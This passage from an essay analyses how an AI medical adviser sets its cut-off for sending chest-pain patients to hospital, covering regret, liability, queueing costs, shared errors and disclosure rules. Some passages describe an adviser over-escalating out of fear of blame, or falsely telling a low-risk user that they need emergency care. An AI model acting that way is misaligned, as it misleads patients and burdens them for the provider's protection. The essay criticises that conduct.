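On a rival view, regret aversion is a bias that an adviser should help people correct. Howard describes studies suggesting that parents who are reluctant to vaccinate expect more regret if a vaccine harms their child than if the disease does similar harm. Suppose that for every 100,000 children vaccinated, a vaccine seriously harms one and protects ten from equally serious harm by the disease. A parent who would regret a vaccine injury more than ten times as much as an injury from the disease will refuse, leaving the child with ten times the risk. The parent's regret may be real, but the child bears the risk.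 Howard argues that the parent's future pain shouldn't count here, even as a tie-breaker.

Howard considers a principle that would explain this: predicted regret counts against a decision only if it points to something the person already cares about. If 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it because it loses value quickly, the loss of value is the reason not to buy it. A buyer who has already allowed for that learns nothing new from the 80% figure. A patient with chest pain who says "I'd never forgive myself if my children lost me" may be pointing to a loss that the 24 leaves out. If so, the adviser should increase the 24. If the 24 already includes the children's loss, adding the regret counts that loss twice.

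Howard thinks the principle fails for experiences that change what a person values. Some people with recurrent lymphoma have very intensive chemotherapy followed by a stem-cell transplant. Beforehand, they often see death as the only alternative, but afterwards a significant number say they wouldn't consent again. A new patient can learn from their regret that she can't imagine the ordeal in advance, but she can't learn from it what to choose. *'First ensure no regret'* (2023) similarly argues that the most valuable information for a patient giving consent is about the futures they may regret.

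A few hours of tests for chest pain rarely change anyone's values, so the simpler principle suits most triage advice, but advice about major surgery is a harder case.

There is also disagreement about when regret is justified. In *Regret*, McQueen (2024) argues that many of our regrets are unwarranted, and McQueen (2017) concludes that people should worry much less about future regret. Howard thinks regret can be fitting even without a mistake. In one of her examples, someone sells a lottery ticket for $20 when it has a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars. The ticket is worth $10 on average, so selling it is sensible, yet regret is fitting if it wins. An adviser doesn't have to settle this dispute, because selling the ticket was the better choice beforehand even if regret would be fitting after it wins. The same is true of sending home the patient at 3%.

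Djulbegovic and colleagues defend a role for regret in rational decisions, particularly if people keep its useful parts, such as learning and thinking through consequences, and drop the self-blame. That is a good reason to ask patients about regret, but asking can influence them. *Increasing organ donation via anticipated regret (INORDAR)* cites a study in which students who rated how they would feel after unsafe sex reported more condom use five months later. An assistant that asks "How would you feel if you stayed at home and it was a heart attack?" may therefore push people towards hospital. It should also ask how they would feel about a wasted night in the emergency department, although that is much less vivid.

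If patients have heard the probability and describe their regret as a loss of their own, an AI adviser can reasonably count it. The adviser has much less reason to assume that regret when patients haven't described it. A family's regret is also a poor reason to override a patient who understands the risk and would rather stay at home.

### Fear of blame

When a doctor or company escalates for fear of blame, the patient bears the burden of protecting them. In the earlier example, 12 units of legal harm from a miss lowered the doctor's cut-off to 2.7%. If an adviser used that cut-off for a million patients at 3% risk, the patients would together lose 250,000 more units than if they had all waited, which is as much harm as about 10,400 missed cases. The advice would also mislead them, because people take "you should go to hospital" as a judgement about their own health. Djulbegovic and colleagues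 cite a definition of conflict of interest that lists the desire to avoid a lawsuit alongside financial gain.

Legal liability gives companies a reason to build an accurate adviser, but it produces the right cut-off only if the company's losses from a miss and from a needless work-up are in the same ratio as the patient's. A company that expected to pay 12 units for a miss and half a unit for a needless work-up would choose a cut-off of 4%. Patients probably sue over needless scans much less often than this example assumes, so most companies would choose a lower cut-off.

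Doctors' own distress is a real harm, but there are better remedies for it than ordering extra tests for later patients. *Regret among primary care physicians* concludes that regret can be devastating for doctors even when the harm was unavoidable, and recommends peer support and a way to review cases that ended badly.

A company may also decide that its assistant shouldn't assess chest pain at all. This is legitimate if the assistant tells users about the restriction, for example by saying "We don't assess chest pain, so please call a doctor." It would not be honest for the assistant to say "your symptoms need emergency care" if it puts the risk at 0.1%.

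### What over-escalation costs

The loss of 1 unit for a needless work-up covers all its effects on the patient, including later ones. For example, a scan may reveal an incidental finding that is unrelated to the chest pain but leads to more tests. If this happened to 10% of patients and caused each of them a loss of 2 units, it would account for a fifth of the 1 unit.

Tests can also lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have caused harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues give figures for a thousand women over 50 who have yearly mammograms for ten years. Screening prevents one death from breast cancer, but causes 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals. Suppose an unnecessary removal is as bad as 20 false alarms. Screening is then worthwhile if a death is worse than 90 false alarms, using the lowest figures, or 400, using the highest.

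The running example leaves out the effect on other patients. Suppose an emergency department treats patients one at a time, at an average rate of ten an hour, and eight arrive each hour at random. The standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of 24 minutes. With nine arrivals an hour, the wait rises to 54 minutes. The extra arrival therefore costs the other eight patients half an hour each, or four hours in total. If an hour's delay does 0.1 units of harm on average, each arrival costs other people 0.4 units, whether or not the new patient is sick. Writing $E$ for this cost, the cut-off becomes

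$$p^*=\frac{H+E}{H+B}=\frac{1.4}{25}=5.6\%$$

At a quieter time, when arrivals rise from four to five an hour, the extra waiting totals only eight minutes and the cut-off barely changes. These figures are only illustrative, because real departments have several doctors and see the most urgent patients first. But delays do grow fastest when a department is nearly full.

A patient might object to being told to stay at home because the hospital is busy. A health service can reply that the people it advises also have to wait for care, so a cut-off that accounts for delays may serve them all better over time. That reply is weaker for a private assistant whose user expects advice in their own interest. It could give the medical advice first and mention the queue separately.

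Over-escalation also uses public money. Fujii and Osaki consider a government that plans its health budget assuming that patients maximise expected utility. In their earlier example, regret lowered the cut-off from 31% to 20%. If patients' probabilities of illness are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the share seeking treatment rises from 69% to 80%, and the government pays about 16% more than it planned. The even spread is unrealistic, since most people with a cough have a low risk of serious illness. Fujii and Osaki add that people who are more sensitive to regret may get more than their share of a service that everyone funds.

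Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that using expected value inherently leads to overtreatment. At the 2.7% cut-off in their tuberculosis example, 36 out of 37 patients don't have the disease. But the ratio behind that cut-off covers only illness and death. If each course of treatment also took 3 units of money and clinic time from other patients, the cut-off would rise to about 11%. The objection is a good reason to count these missing losses, which an expected value calculation can include.

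### One adviser for millions of patients

An adviser that serves millions of people can rely on averages in a way that a single doctor can't. Suppose a doctor sends home ten patients, each with a 3% risk of having a disease. There is a 26% chance that at least one has it, in which case working up all ten would have been better. The chance that waiting would turn out worse was about 3% for the hospital that chose one rule for a thousand such patients. That chance is practically zero for an adviser with a million patients, about 30,000 of whom have the disease, if the cases are independent.

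This removes one reason for the provider to be regret-averse, but it doesn't remove the risk for patients. Each patient has only one life, and the 30,000 who go home sick gain nothing from the needless work-ups that the other 970,000 avoid. Averaging over many patients therefore doesn't settle how much weight a patient should give their own regret. The case for expected value still depends on whether the losses are right for each patient.

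Averaging over many patients also doesn't protect against a mistake in the probability. If the true risk is 5% and the adviser reports 3%, each patient loses 0.25 units on average by waiting, and a million patients lose 250,000. Minimax regret limits the largest average loss from such a mistake, but its recommendation doesn't depend on the number of patients, because adding patients multiplies the possible regret from both actions equally. With a range of 0.5% to 6%, the largest regret per patient is 0.5 units from waiting and 0.88 from the work-up, so minimax regret recommends waiting for one patient or a million. A Bayesian's expected losses also grow in proportion to the number of patients.

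Sharing one adviser concentrates the harm from its errors. Suppose a thousand separate advisers each serve a thousand patients, and each has a 10% chance of an error that costs its patients a combined 250 units. If the errors are independent, the total loss will usually be between 20,000 and 30,000 units. A single adviser serving all million patients, with the same chance of error, would cause no loss 90% of the time and a loss of 250,000 units the other 10%. The average loss is 25,000 units in both cases. Extra protection against the single adviser's error makes sense only if one large failure is worse than the same harm spread out. It could be worse if, for instance, the adviser sent everyone to already crowded hospitals in the same week.

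A shared error is also easier to find. If the provider follows up 2,000 patients whom the adviser put at 3%, it should find about 60 cases, or about 100 if the true risk is 5%. A small clinic with 100 such patients would have to distinguish three cases from five, which is harder. If the provider corrects the error after 10,000 patients, the loss is 2,500 units instead of 250,000. Follow-up therefore limits the total regret without making the advice more cautious for everyone. It has to include people who stayed at home, and errors that affect only a small group will take longer to find.

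### Who sets the ratio

The table shows where different parties might set the cut-off if each added its own losses to the patient's losses of 24 and 1. The added figures are invented.

| Who sets the cut-off | Added losses | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | None | 4% |
| Doctor | 12 for legal harm after a miss | 2.7% |
| Hospital | 0.4 per arrival for delays to others | 5.6% |
| Insurer | 3 per work-up for the bill | 16% |
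| Developer | 12 for legal harm after a miss, 1 for annoying a user with a needless warning | 5.3% |

A patient with a 5% risk would get the work-up under the patient's or doctor's cut-off, but not under the other three.

The patient has the strongest claim because the patient bears most of the loss. In a commentary described by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Kathleen Creel and colleagues argue that AI should put patients' values first. In their survey of American patient-advocacy groups, most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader, and most were concerned that uncertainty would be handled without considering their values. Creel and colleagues favour either giving doctors the AI's probability, so that they can apply the patient's values, or having the AI tailor its recommendation to those values for a doctor to review. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* adds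 that patients should understand why a decision fits their values, which requires more than explaining how the algorithm works. But someone with chest pain may have no settled view, or no time to form one, so the adviser needs a default.

Leaving the choice to doctors makes the advice depend on who is on duty. Stanford Medicine quotes Shachter, who studies the use of decision theory in medical AI, as saying that most radiologists in one study ordered further tests at a probability of around 1%, while some did so at around 3%. Those cut-offs imply cost ratios of 99 and 32. Most of the radiologists would order further tests for a patient with a 2% risk, but the others would not.

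Hospitals know how crowded they are and insurers know what tests cost, but both have budgets to protect. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports Isaac Kohane's argument that training on human feedback can lead AI to amplify the values of doctors, administrators or insurers.

In practice, developers often decide whose losses and regret count. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) says that they largely set performance targets and that it is often unclear how far they consider users' preferences. Doctors interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* worried that AI tools favour sensitivity and so produce more false positives.

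A regulator could set one cut-off for everybody, which would be consistent but would ignore differences in what patients stand to gain or lose. It would be better to set a public default with patients and let individuals change it. Hospitals could add the cost of delays, as long as they showed it separately.

### What developers must disclose

None of this works if users can't see the cut-off. American rules have apparently not required developers to disclose the losses behind a predictive tool's cut-off. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health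 IT Certification Program* (2026) gives a similar summary. Neither mentions a cut-off or the relative losses used to set one.

In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule that removes even this requirement, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect in late December and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

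The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says in separate guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), that some software for health professionals doesn't count as a device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, general method, data and validation results, and that the software point out missing patient information. Developers could include the cut-off when describing the method, but the FDA doesn't specifically recommend disclosing it or the cost ratio.

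Many chest-pain advisers would not qualify for this exemption, because software that supports urgent decisions or gives recommendations to patients remains a device. For example, the FDA would oversee a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements for a similar tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary medical information.

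*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label that would show how a tool behaves in test cases where the right choice depends on values. The label might show, for example, that a tool's choices match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. For a chest-pain adviser, a useful label would also give the cut-off, the cost ratio and whose losses the ratio includes. It should show whether the displayed probability already reflects the cost ratio, so that a hospital doesn't apply it twice.
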